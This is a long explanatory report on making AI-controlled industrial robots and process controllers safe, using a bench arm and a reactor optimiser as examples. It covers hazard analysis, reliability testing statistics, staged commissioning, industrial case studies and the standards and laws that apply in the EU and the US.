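Until someone can certify the balancing policy, Ding and colleagues suggest limiting walking speed to what the robot can recover from and using physical protection against falls. Keeping people farther away than the robot can fall would be one such measure. They also describe a learned monitor that predicts whether the robot can still stop safely and triggers a stop before stopping safely becomes impossible. It works like the recoverable region in a Simplex design, but its estimate is statistical and doesn't provide the evidence needed for certification. Where the task allows, a wide wheeled base that stays upright without power avoids the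 problem.

Safety standards for robots that need active control to stay balanced are still being written. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* is a committee draft. Novanta, a company in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. The group wants to define the safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. Prather's *The Future of Humanoid Standards* calls stability the number one safety concern and proposes two sets of standards, one for how to measure stability and one for how a humanoid should behave when it becomes unstable.

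### Limits in a process plant

In the reactor, the equivalent of a joint stop is a limit on the optimiser's commands. Engineers usually add several kinds of protection because each covers different failures. The settings here are illustrative.

| Measure | Reactor example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Setpoint clamp | The controller accepts only 75 to 85 °C | The cooling fails and the temperature rises above the setpoint |
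| Rate limit | The setpoint moves by at most 1 °C every ten minutes | The setpoint slowly reaches a wrong value |
| Interlock | The catalyst valve stays shut until a flow meter confirms that cooling water is running | The cooling fails after the catalyst is in |
| Safety instrumented system | A separate thermometer, computer and valve start full cooling at a reading of 95 °C | The separate system fails, or a shared cause disables both systems |

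The clamp lowers the optimiser's dangerous setpoint of 100 °C to 85 °C, at which full cooling can still remove more than twice the heat that the reaction gives off. The clamp also needs a lower limit because, in some processes, a reactor that runs too cold accumulates unreacted material, which can later react all at once.

The rate limit gives people time to notice a mistake. It should apply to the optimiser's ordinary changes but not to emergency cooling, which has to act immediately.

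A safety instrumented system has to be independent of the normal controls, so it cannot rely on their thermometer. The optimiser must also be unable to change the safety system's settings or switch it off.

An AI component can undermine such a system by making it act too often. Engineers typically design these systems for no more than about one demand a year, where a demand is an occasion when the system has to act. An optimiser that proposes a setpoint every five minutes makes about 105,000 proposals a year. If 1 in 1,000 is dangerous and nothing else stops the dangerous ones, the system faces about 105 demands a year. A system rated at safety integrity level 2, a common grade, fails on between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 demands. At 1 in 200, it would fail to stop a dangerous proposal about every two years.

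A clamp should intercept most of these proposals first. However, under the process industry's rules, engineers can claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from protection in an ordinary control system, which would lengthen the interval to only 19 years. To claim more, they have to put the clamp in safety-rated equipment or add another independent measure.

### What the limits cost

Tighter limits slow the work. If the bench arm's tool travels 1.2 m for each part, the travel takes 1.2 s at full speed and 4.8 s at 250 mm/s. At 1,000 parts a day, the slower speed adds an hour of travel time daily.

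Separation monitoring can slow a robot's work far more when people are often nearby. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, simulated a pick-and-place robot for 15,000 seconds alongside recorded human movements. With the standard rule, which assumes the person keeps walking towards the robot at constant speed, the robot averaged 15 percent of its normal speed and completed 41 laps. With a filter that predicted the person's motion from their acceleration and let the arm swerve, the robot completed 994.

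However, the swerving arm strayed from its planned path and could hit a fixture or confuse the worker. A second version kept the arm closer to its path, reducing the average deviation by 63 percent. Both versions also need a sensor that measures people's movements reliably enough for a safety function.

Tight limits can also leave little reason to use AI. An optimiser that may set temperatures only between 79 and 81 °C has little to optimise. If a fence keeps the worker out and a fixture holds every housing in the same place, the bench arm can return to recorded positions and needs no neural network. AI is most useful where parts, positions and people vary, which is also where designers find it hardest to set tight limits in advance.

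## How is such a system tested and brought into service?

Safety layers and physical limits protect only against hazards the designer has identified, so testing starts with a hazard analysis, before anyone connects the AI component to a motor.

### Finding the hazards with STPA

Older hazard analysis methods mostly look for parts that might break. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which Leveson developed, also covers accidents in which every part works as specified. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its legs were expected to produce false touchdown signals as they unfolded, but the software's requirements didn't mention this, so the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

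The method has four steps:

1. List the losses and hazards. A loss is anything the people concerned find unacceptable, such as an injury. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions, such as "the arm clamps a hand with more than 140 N".
2. Draw the control structure, which shows what each controller commands and what feedback it gets.
3. For each command, list the situations in which it would lead to a hazard.
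4. Work out how each of those situations could arise, including cases where the command is right but the machine doesn't carry it out.

A hazard has to be a state the machine should never be in. "A worker is near the arm" doesn't count, because the bench is designed for a worker to be there.

Step 3 uses Leveson's four kinds of control error. The table applies them to the bench arm's command to retract the tool from the housing.

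| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The network doesn't give it | A finger is trapped between the part and the housing, and the tool stays where it is |
| The network gives it | The worker's forearm is behind the tool as it moves back |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The tool moves back before the gripper has let go and pulls the housing off the bench |
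| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The tool moves past its resting place and into the worker |

An analyst has to specify the situation that makes retracting unsafe, because the command sounds harmless on its own. A complete entry names the controller, the type of error, the command, the situation and the hazard. One example is "the network does not give the retract command while a finger is trapped, so the arm clamps a hand with more than 140 N".

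In Step 4, analysts look for causes. The gripper may hide the finger from the camera, or the arm may be partway through an action chunk. The safety layer may block the network's command because the worker's other arm is behind the tool. Someone may have pressed the emergency stop and locked the brakes. Each cause leads to a different requirement, such as a force sensor that triggers a release or a way to move the arm without drive power.

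Leveson and Thomas advise against leaving a situation out of the analysis just because a safeguard already covers it, since the safeguard may not work. This advice suits learned components well because nobody can read a network's rules. A cautious analyst therefore assumes that the network may give any command in any situation, and uses the resulting list of commands and situations to test the safety layer.

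The handbook reports that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and many more. Leveson invented the method, so independent comparisons would be stronger evidence. STPA also assigns no probabilities, so it can't show how reliable a safeguard has to be.

### Target failure rates

Machine safety standards specify that reliability as a maximum rate of dangerous failures per hour. One standard grades safety functions by performance level and another by safety integrity level (SIL). The limits below come from *Safety of machinery* (2022), a guide from ZVEI, the German electrical industry association. The last two columns show how long a test would have to run without a failure to demonstrate each rate with 95 percent confidence.

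| Performance level | SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Years on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.4 |
| b | 1 | below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 |
| c | 1 | below 3 in 1 million | 1 million | 114 |
| d | 2 | below 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 340 |
| e | 3 | below 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 |

A designer chooses the level based on how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. The bench arm could injure a worker permanently, and the worker's hands are within its reach more than a twentieth of the time, which counts as frequent exposure. That calls for level d if the worker could realistically avoid the arm, and level e otherwise.

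For relays and switches, engineers calculate the hourly failure rate from data on how often such components fail and how well the system detects faults. IFA (2017), a guide from the German accident insurers' research institute, explains that systematic errors, including software faults, need separate measures.

### Why testing alone cannot prove these rates

If a machine fails dangerously λ times an hour on average, its chance of running for T hours without a dangerous failure is e^(−λT). For 95 percent confidence, a machine that just misses the target must have no more than a 5 percent chance of passing the test, so λT must be about 3. If the target is one dangerous failure per million hours, the test must run for 3 million hours without one, or about 340 years on one machine. If one dangerous failure occurs during the test, the required time rises to about 4.7 million hours.

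Two papers from 1993 made this argument well known. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered aircraft software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for over a million years on average before its first failure, and even with 10,000 copies running together, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

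Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, also showed that finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because the frequent faults show up early and the rare ones remain. In one military control system, testers took almost 12 times as long to reach the 130th failure as the 40th, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

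Even a long enough test proves little if conditions in service differ from those in the test. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, point out that testers must detect every failure, and that the inputs in service must have exactly the same distribution as those in the test. They describe a developer who was certain that a program didn't depend on satellite positioning, but the program soon stopped working properly when assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

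A system may be more reliable than testing can demonstrate. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, calculated that if airliners' critical systems were only as reliable as testing can demonstrate, there could be 500,000 fatal accidents a year. The actual number was about 40 from all causes, but the airlines learned this only by flying the aircraft.

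### Ways to shorten the test

Running many machines at once shortens the calendar time. A thousand arms need 3,000 hours each, or about four months of continuous operation. But they must all run the same software in the same conditions, and any people working beside them bear the risk of the test.

Bishop argues that a fleet can also become safer as it runs, because engineers fix faults once they appear. Suppose the software has N dangerous faults, each failure has a chance p_fix of leading to a successful fix, and each has a chance p_acc of causing an accident. Then

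expected accidents over the fleet's lifetime ≤ N × p_acc / p_fix.

With one fault, a p_acc of 0.001 and a p_fix of 0.1, the limit is 0.01 accidents, provided the whole fleet stops while engineers attempt each fix. Bishop acknowledges that early users may face a higher risk. The argument also applies poorly to neural networks, because it depends on fixes adding no new faults, and retraining a network can change its response to any input.

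Simulation can make testing much faster, particularly for slow processes. The reactor's optimiser makes 12 decisions an hour, or 36 million in 3 million hours. If a simulator takes a tenth of a second for each, one computer can test them all in 42 days. The bench arm makes 18,000 decisions an hour, so the same test would take one computer 171 years, but a thousand computers could finish it in about two months.

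Butler and Finelli noted this exception for slow systems but considered it of little use for real-time control. Computing has become much cheaper since then. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that computers can now simulate very extensive tests, but point out that the main doubt is then whether the test software and the method of judging each result are correct. If the simulator gets friction at the edge of the hole wrong, 54 billion simulated decisions won't give a reliable estimate of how often real parts jam.

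Rare-event sampling reduces the number of tests by concentrating on difficult conditions. Suppose glare affects 1 insertion in 10,000, and the arm moves dangerously in 1 of every 100 insertions with glare. In normal operation, glare then causes one dangerous movement per million insertions. If engineers instead test 10,000 insertions with glare, they will see about 100 dangerous movements. Dividing the rate in these tests by 10,000 gives the rate in normal operation. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng et al., 2023) used a related method to speed up tests of self-driving cars by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

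The weakness is that engineers have to know how common glare is, and they sample only conditions that a person or a search program has selected to vary.

### A risk budget for the arm

The remaining option is to show that the safety layer, rather than the network, is reliable. Designers can use a risk budget to determine how reliable the layer has to be. According to the National Academies committee, they often divide the tolerable risk among a machine's subsystems and give each a target.

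Suppose the bench arm makes 100 wrong decisions a day and 1 percent of them are hazardous, which is twice the share in the earlier estimate. If the safety layer misses 1 hazardous decision in 1,000, then

100 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.001 dangerous events a day,

or one every 2.7 years. This assumes that the network and the layer fail independently.

| Change | Time between dangerous events |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7 years |
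| The network makes a tenth as many mistakes | 27 years |
| The layer misses 1 in 10,000 | 27 years |
| In 1% of hazardous decisions, a shared cause also disables the layer | 3 months |
| The same shared cause, but the layer otherwise misses 1 in 10,000 | 3 months |

If the arm works eight hours a day, one event in 1,000 days is one in 8,000 hours. By a rough comparison, that rate is too high even for performance level a, the lowest level. To get below one event per million hours, the layer would have to miss fewer than 1 in 125,000 hazardous decisions.

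A tester can check this much faster by staging hazardous motions than by waiting for the network to make mistakes. By Ladkin and Littlewood's formula, showing that the layer misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 hazardous motions requires it to stop 3,000 in a row. A test rig with a dummy hand that stages one motion every ten seconds would take about eight hours. Showing fewer than 1 in 125,000 requires 375,000 motions, or 43 days. But the staged motions have to resemble the ones the network will actually make, and nobody knows all of those.

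*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* considers a complex controller backed up by a program so simple that it may contain no faults at all. Mathematical proof can support the claim that the program has no faults, even where testing can't. If the complex controller fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the simple program has any fault, the chance that both fail is at most 1 in a million. The example then adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of a common cause, such as a misunderstood requirement, which brings the total to 11 in a million. The common cause accounts for about nine-tenths of that total.

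Some safety experts distrust such calculations. Dobbe lists among Leveson's lessons that probabilities may not be the best way to understand or communicate risk. A budget leaves out any hazard the analyst hasn't listed, and its precise-looking figures can hide the omission. Littlewood and Strigini reply that people who disagree about which safety practices work best can't settle the matter without estimating how often accidents would follow from each. For the bench arm, STPA would reveal that a blocked retraction can trap a finger, and the budget would then show whether that happens often enough to justify another sensor.

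### Commissioning in stages

Engineers can then give the AI component authority in stages, each of which can reveal problems that the earlier ones couldn't.

| Stage | Example | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Offline replay | The network processes recorded images, and engineers compare its actions with the recorded ones | Where its own actions would have led |
| Simulation | The network controls a simulated arm | Effects that the simulator leaves out or gets wrong |
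| Hardware in the loop | The real control computer runs the network and controls a simulated arm | How real motors, parts and people behave |
| Running without authority | The network receives live images, but its commands only go into a log | Where its own actions would have led |
| Advice to operators | The optimiser proposes a setpoint and an operator decides | How it performs without the operator |
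| Narrow authority | The optimiser may choose 79 to 81 °C, or the arm works behind a fence at 250 mm/s | What happens outside those limits |
| Wider authority | Engineers extend the range or speed in steps | Very rare events |

The network's errors never affect the next image during offline replay or while it runs without authority, so it could pass both stages and still drift off course once it controls the arm. These stages suit the reactor's optimiser better, because an experienced operator can judge each setpoint on its own.

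Hardware-in-the-loop testing is the first stage at which engineers can measure the delays of the actual control computer and network connection. They can also safely disconnect a cable or freeze the image to check that the safety layer responds.

Running the system without authority over the actuators can produce evidence quickly. An optimiser that proposes a setpoint every five minutes makes 3,000 proposals in about ten days. If all of them are acceptable, that suggests fewer than 1 in 1,000 are bad. But consecutive proposals are nearly identical, so they provide less evidence than 3,000 independent tests would, and a ten-day run in summer does not test how the optimiser handles winter cooling water conditions.

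At the advice stage, a high acceptance rate can mean that the proposals are good or that the operators have stopped checking them. Engineers can find out which by occasionally inserting a bad proposal that the system will not carry out even if the operator approves it.

Before each stage begins, the team should set the criteria for moving on to the next stage and for returning to an earlier one. Otherwise, they may treat an unexplained near miss as acceptable when facing a production deadline.

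### Drift and model updates

A machine that passed every stage can become less safe without any change to its software, for example when gripper pads wear down, a supplier changes the colour of the housings, or a technician replaces a lamp. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, note that real-world performance is necessarily lower than test estimates because test data never cover everything. They also warn that data can go out of date gradually or through a sudden event.

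Monitoring can detect such drift before anyone gets hurt. One useful measure is how often the safety layer intervenes. If it averages five interventions a day, 15 or more in one day would happen by chance only about once in 12 years, so the team should find out what has changed. The National Academies committee recommends an "outer loop" in which the system detects and characterizes situations the training data did not cover, and engineers collect data on them and retrain the model.

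Evidence from operation applies only to the exact software version that produced it, so each retrained version needs new evidence. A faulty correction can make the new version worse than the old one. Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 1993 that only a long run without failures could restore confidence after a fix. If a company updates the network on 1,000 arms every month, each version accumulates at most 730,000 hours before the next one replaces it, about a quarter of the 3 million needed for level d.

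A practical procedure is to repeat the early stages for each new version, including every situation in which an earlier version failed. The new version can then run alongside the old one without controlling the machine, while engineers examine the cases where the two disagree. They also need to be able to restore the old version quickly. Zheng and colleagues recommend keeping versioned specifications of what the AI component outputs, including units and coordinate systems, and updating them along with the model and its training data. Otherwise, a new network that outputs changes in position instead of absolute positions could pass its own tests and then send the arm to the wrong place.

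An update can make the system more dangerous even if the safety layer stays the same. In a risk budget like the bench arm's, a new network that makes ten hazardous decisions a day instead of one produces ten times as many dangerous events.

### What industrial users have done

Google went through several of these stages when it introduced AI to its data-centre cooling. In 2016 an AI system began recommending settings to operators. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google then let the system control the cooling directly, partly because carrying out the recommendations took operators too much effort.

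Every five minutes, the system uses readings from thousands of sensors to predict the effects of possible actions. It discards actions whose effects are too uncertain and checks the rest against the operators' safety limits. The local control system checks the chosen action again before carrying it out. Operators can switch the AI off at any time, and conventional rules take over if it fails. Google also restricted the AI to a narrower range than it could have used, accepting smaller energy savings. Savings rose from 12 percent to about 30 percent within months.

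A later trial suggests that savings depend heavily on what the system is compared with. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reported savings of about 9 and 13 percent at two sites compared with the existing controllers. Cooling is a relatively safe first application because a mistake is more likely to overheat servers than to injure someone.

In early 2022, a controller from the Japanese automation company Yokogawa ran part of a distillation process at a JSR chemical plant for 35 days, operating valves that people had previously adjusted by hand. Yokogawa had trained the controller by reinforcement learning in a plant simulator, and the plant's conventional control system remained in place. After about a year of operation, the plant's owner adopted the controller permanently, and the companies reported that it used 40 percent less steam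 than manual control.

In 2025 Yokogawa and the oil company Aramco reported that several such controllers were running together at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. They reported early savings of 10 to 15 percent in steam and in the chemical that removes acid gases.

Robots in factories have shorter records. The company Figure reported in 2025 that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at a BMW plant in over 1,250 hours of operation. The table shows what these running times could demonstrate at 95 percent confidence if no dangerous failure had occurred.

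| Operation | Hours | Dangerous failure rate it could rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Yokogawa's 35-day trial | 840 | More than 1 in 280 hours |
| Yokogawa's first year | about 8,800 | More than 1 in 2,900 hours |
| Figure's robots at BMW | 1,250 | More than 1 in 420 hours |
| Needed for performance level d | 3 million | More than 1 in 1 million hours |

The companies published these results themselves and reported savings and output in more detail than safety-layer interventions or near misses. Google disclosed too little about its Mercedes-Benz pilot for even this rough calculation.

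## What do standards and law require?

A standard describes an accepted way to make a machine safe, and manufacturers usually follow it voluntarily. A law sets requirements that every machine on the market must meet. The European Union links the two through harmonised standards, which it has officially recognised for a particular law. If a machine complies with one, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Without one, the manufacturer has to prove compliance some other way. This is a common problem with AI because most of the relevant standards are unfinished.

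### Three ways to combine AI with a safety function

A safety function keeps a machine in a safe state, or returns it to one, when a particular hazard arises. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), distinguishes three ways to combine safety functions with AI.

| Combination | Bench arm | Reactor |
|---|---|---|
| AI inside the safety function | A neural network looks for people in camera images and stops the arm | A neural network predicts a runaway reaction and starts full cooling |
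| Conventional safety function around AI-controlled equipment | A laser scanner stops an arm that a neural network guides | A separate thermometer and computer start full cooling, whatever setpoint the optimiser chose |
| AI used to design the safety function | A language model writes the program that stops the arm | A language model writes the interlock for the catalyst valve |

A conventional safety function around AI-controlled equipment is the easiest to justify, because engineers can assess it with established methods. If the AI is inside the safety function, its mistakes become dangerous failures of the safeguard. If AI only helps design the system, the finished program contains no neural network, so engineers can check it like any other program, as long as they don't rely on a check that the same AI wrote.

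TR 5469 provides information but sets no requirements. It notes that mature functional safety standards don't cover AI, and that some explicitly forbid it. Whether a model can fit the existing rules depends largely on whether anyone understands the relationship it represents. Engineers can check a model of how heat speeds up a reaction against known chemistry, but they have no comparable theory for checking a model that recognizes a hand in an image. TR 5469 also warns that a model that keeps learning in service gradually drifts from its tested behaviour.

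ISO and IEC are developing a successor, TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, which will set requirements. Part 1 covers the same three combinations, and engineers are to use it alongside existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Part 3 will contain examples. It was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, so its contents could change.

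Michael Kindermann, who heads functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, described the dilemma behind this work in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (2025). If he had to defend using AI in a safety system today, he wrote, people would ask why he took the risk. In future, he might have to explain why he didn't use AI that would have prevented an accident.

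### Standards for robot arms and humanoids

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 has one part for the industrial robot itself and another for complete installations. A robot arm's manufacturer would use the first, and the company that installs the arm beside a worker would use the second. According to the website Humanoid Liability, the second part now includes ISO/TS 15066, the earlier specification for robots that share a workspace with people. Requirements for stopping the arm and limiting its speed apply whether a neural network or a fixed program determines its motion.

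The British standards body BSI points out that neither part addresses the risks of a robot that moves around. ISO is developing ISO 25785-1 for self-balancing industrial robots, including humanoids, and it was a committee draft in June 2026. The draft excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator. It also excludes hazards from dangerous loads such as molten metal or acid. A second part will cover installations.

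Novanta gives a three-year timeline for the humanoid standard, which suggests publication around mid-2028. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports on a review of five ISO texts relevant to humanoids and legged robots. None had been published, though the new edition of ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, had reached final approval.

Which standard applies depends on where the robot works. A humanoid that carries boxes in a factory would fall under ISO 25785-1, but the same machine in a shop would fall under ISO 13482. ISO has also started a working draft, ISO 25874, on safety requirements common to industrial and service robots. Another working draft, ISO 26264-1, covers the quality, security and privacy of the datasets used to train humanoids.

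China is moving faster. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that the government recently approved six national standards, including one on how humanoids perceive their surroundings. A draft plan calls for at least 100 key standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The plan covers terminology, interfaces and ways of grading robots' abilities as well as safety and ethics, so the number of standards is a poor measure of how well they will protect workers.

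### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Sellers may keep supplying products that were lawfully on the market before that date. The regulation covers the bench arm, while other laws, such as those on pressure equipment and major chemical accidents, cover most of the reactor's hazards.

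In the EU, manufacturers assess the compliance of most machines themselves. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains that six categories, listed in Part A of Annex I, need an outside assessment. Two concern AI that performs safety functions and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". One covers safety components sold separately, and the other covers systems built into a machine. The outside assessment of a built-in system does not cover the rest of the machine.

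If a neural network guides the bench arm and a laser scanner stops it when someone approaches, the network performs no safety function and doesn't need an outside assessment. If a neural network instead detects the worker and stops the arm, it performs a safety function and needs the assessment if its behaviour counts as self-evolving. The law therefore gives manufacturers a reason to keep AI out of the safeguard, but it may also leave the component most likely to make a dangerous decision without an independent examination.

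The whole control system still has to meet the requirements in section 1.2.1 of Annex III. The right-hand column shows how some of them apply to the bench arm.

| Requirement | Systems covered | Bench arm |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the control logic must not create a hazardous situation | All | The network may miss the hole, but the miss must not injure the worker |
| Neither operators nor the machine may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine learns | All | Learning must not raise the safety-rated speed limit |
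| The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space | Self-evolving | The arm must not reach past the bench or pick up the worker's screwdriver |
| People must always be able to correct the machine to keep it safe | Self-evolving | Engineers can restore an earlier version of the network |

A manufacturer can meet the requirement on logic errors with an imperfect network if a safety layer makes the network's errors harmless. If current technology can't fully achieve one of Annex III's objectives, the manufacturer has to come as close as possible.

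Limits on where a robot arm moves are much easier to enforce than limits on which task it performs, because a mechanical stop limits where the arm can go but not what it picks up.

The regulation also requires records, which could help with the lack of evidence after robot accidents. Manufacturers must enable logs of interventions and safety-software versions, and these logs must be kept for five years. For self-evolving systems, data on the decisions of software-based safety systems must be kept for one year. However, these records are only for proving compliance when a national authority asks for proof. If a conventional scanner protects the worker, the rules don't clearly require a record of the outputs of the arm's neural network.

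Annex III requires designers to try to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", so a robot arm that is safe only while the worker watches it would be hard to justify.

Software updates can shift legal responsibility. If a factory retrains the network in a way the manufacturer didn't plan, and the change creates a new hazard that calls for additional guards, the retraining legally counts as a substantial modification. The factory then takes on the manufacturer's duties for the modified machine.

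### Does a frozen model count as "self-evolving"?

The regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour. A network that keeps learning during use clearly has it, but most networks stop learning before delivery.

The certification company Intertek (2025) argues that these frozen models count too, because the risk comes from learned behaviour that is hard to predict, regardless of when the system learned it. Intertek has a commercial interest in this reading because it sells assessments, and it doesn't name the experts whose interpretations it relies on. But the regulation's criteria for Part A give the reading some support. They include a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty about how to assess the risks of new technology, and both apply to frozen networks.

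Other parts of the text support a narrower reading. Manufacturers have to assess hazards that could arise from the machine's "intended evolution", and the rules on settings mention its "learning phase". A frozen network doesn't evolve after delivery, and its learning phase is over. But if a manufacturer ships a newly trained version every month, the machine's behaviour changes in service even though each version is frozen.

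The dispute may matter less for a camera that detects people, because such devices are also in Part B of Annex I. Manufacturers of Part B products can do their own assessment only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis by EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, says no harmonised standards under the regulation address AI yet. The manufacturer may therefore need an outside assessment under either reading, and planning for one is safer until the European Commission or a court settles the dispute.

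### The Digital Omnibus

The EU's AI Act also sets requirements for AI in products. Its Annex I originally listed machinery in Section A, where the rules for high-risk AI apply directly. The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved machinery to Section B, where most of those rules don't apply directly.

Instead, the Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that Parliament or the Council can block. The acts must apply by 2 August 2028. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) lists the topics they must cover, including risk management, training data, technical documentation, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents.

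The main argument for the change is that it avoids duplicate work. The law firm Cooley explains that the maker of a learned safety component could have faced two sets of obligations for the same product under the original rules. EUROGIP says a manufacturer should now need only one conformity assessment. A single set of rules also reduces the risk that two authorities interpret similar requirements differently.

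The argument against the move to Section B is that it could leave a gap in worker protection. The Machinery Regulation will apply for over 18 months without the new AI requirements, partly because of the move and partly because the Omnibus postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI in products by a year, to August 2028. If the Commission misses its deadline, those rules won't automatically apply to machinery in the meantime. EUROGIP says the requirements are being reorganised rather than abandoned, but that their effect depends on what the Commission writes.

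Another possible gap concerns employers' duties. Article 26 of the AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign trained people to oversee it, and requires employers to inform affected workers before using it. The Omnibus doesn't include Article 26 among the provisions that the delegated acts must reflect. General workplace safety law still applies, but workers could lose a specific right to know that AI is part of the safeguard.

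The new requirements will also cover fewer machines than their name suggests. Under the AI Act, AI in a product is high-risk only if the product requires an outside assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. A network that only guides the arm could count as a safety component because its failure could endanger someone, but the product would not normally require an outside assessment. The dispute over frozen models therefore also affects which safeguards will have to meet the new requirements.

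Until there are AI standards for machinery, the Omnibus lets manufacturers show compliance by following harmonised standards written for the AI Act. Authorities will then presume that their systems meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI.

### Guidance for industrial plants

Process plants have separate guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. CISA and ASD's ACSC published it in December 2025 with other US agencies and partners in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. The table applies the guidance's four principles to the reactor.

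| Principle | What it could mean for the reactor |
|---|---|
| Understand AI | Operators learn to check the optimiser against other instruments and keep practising manual control |
| Consider how AI would be used in the plant | The company first asks whether a conventional method would work as well |
| Establish governance and assurance | Someone is clearly responsible for the optimiser, and engineers test it away from the live plant first |
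| Embed oversight and failsafe practices | Conventional or manual control takes over if the optimiser fails |

The agencies advise against letting language models make safety decisions because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and because language models can give operators plausible but false information.

The guidance also warns that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. It recommends limiting such control unless a person is involved, and setting safety thresholds that trigger human intervention. These measures go further than asking an operator to approve every setpoint.

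It also recommends sending data out of the control network without giving the AI permanent access back in. This is easy to do with an optimiser that only gives advice, since an operator enters the setpoint. An optimiser that changes the setpoint itself needs a route back in, which the company has to secure.

The agencies encourage plant owners to follow the guidance, but it creates no legal duties or penalties. They also acknowledge that current AI standards mostly address ordinary information technology and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards that industrial plants require.

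### US workplace rules

US workplace law places the main duty on the employer. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards likely to cause death or serious injury. Federal rules also require guards on dangerous machines and procedures for isolating them from power during maintenance. These rules apply to the bench arm with or without AI, and they set no maximum error rate for a neural network.

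The federal workplace regulator, OSHA, has traditionally regulated robots through these general rules rather than a dedicated robot standard. Its inspectors can still use industry standards as evidence that an industry recognizes a hazard and knows how to reduce it. Le Fil Robotique reports that the humanoid robot maker Agility Robotics has urged US policymakers to favour voluntary standards over binding regulation, and notes that the company would benefit commercially from its recommendations.

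The reactor could face stricter requirements. If a plant holds more than a specified amount of certain hazardous chemicals, OSHA's process safety rules require the employer to review the safety effects of a change in technology or procedures before making it. Letting an optimiser instead of an operator set the temperature would normally count as such a change.
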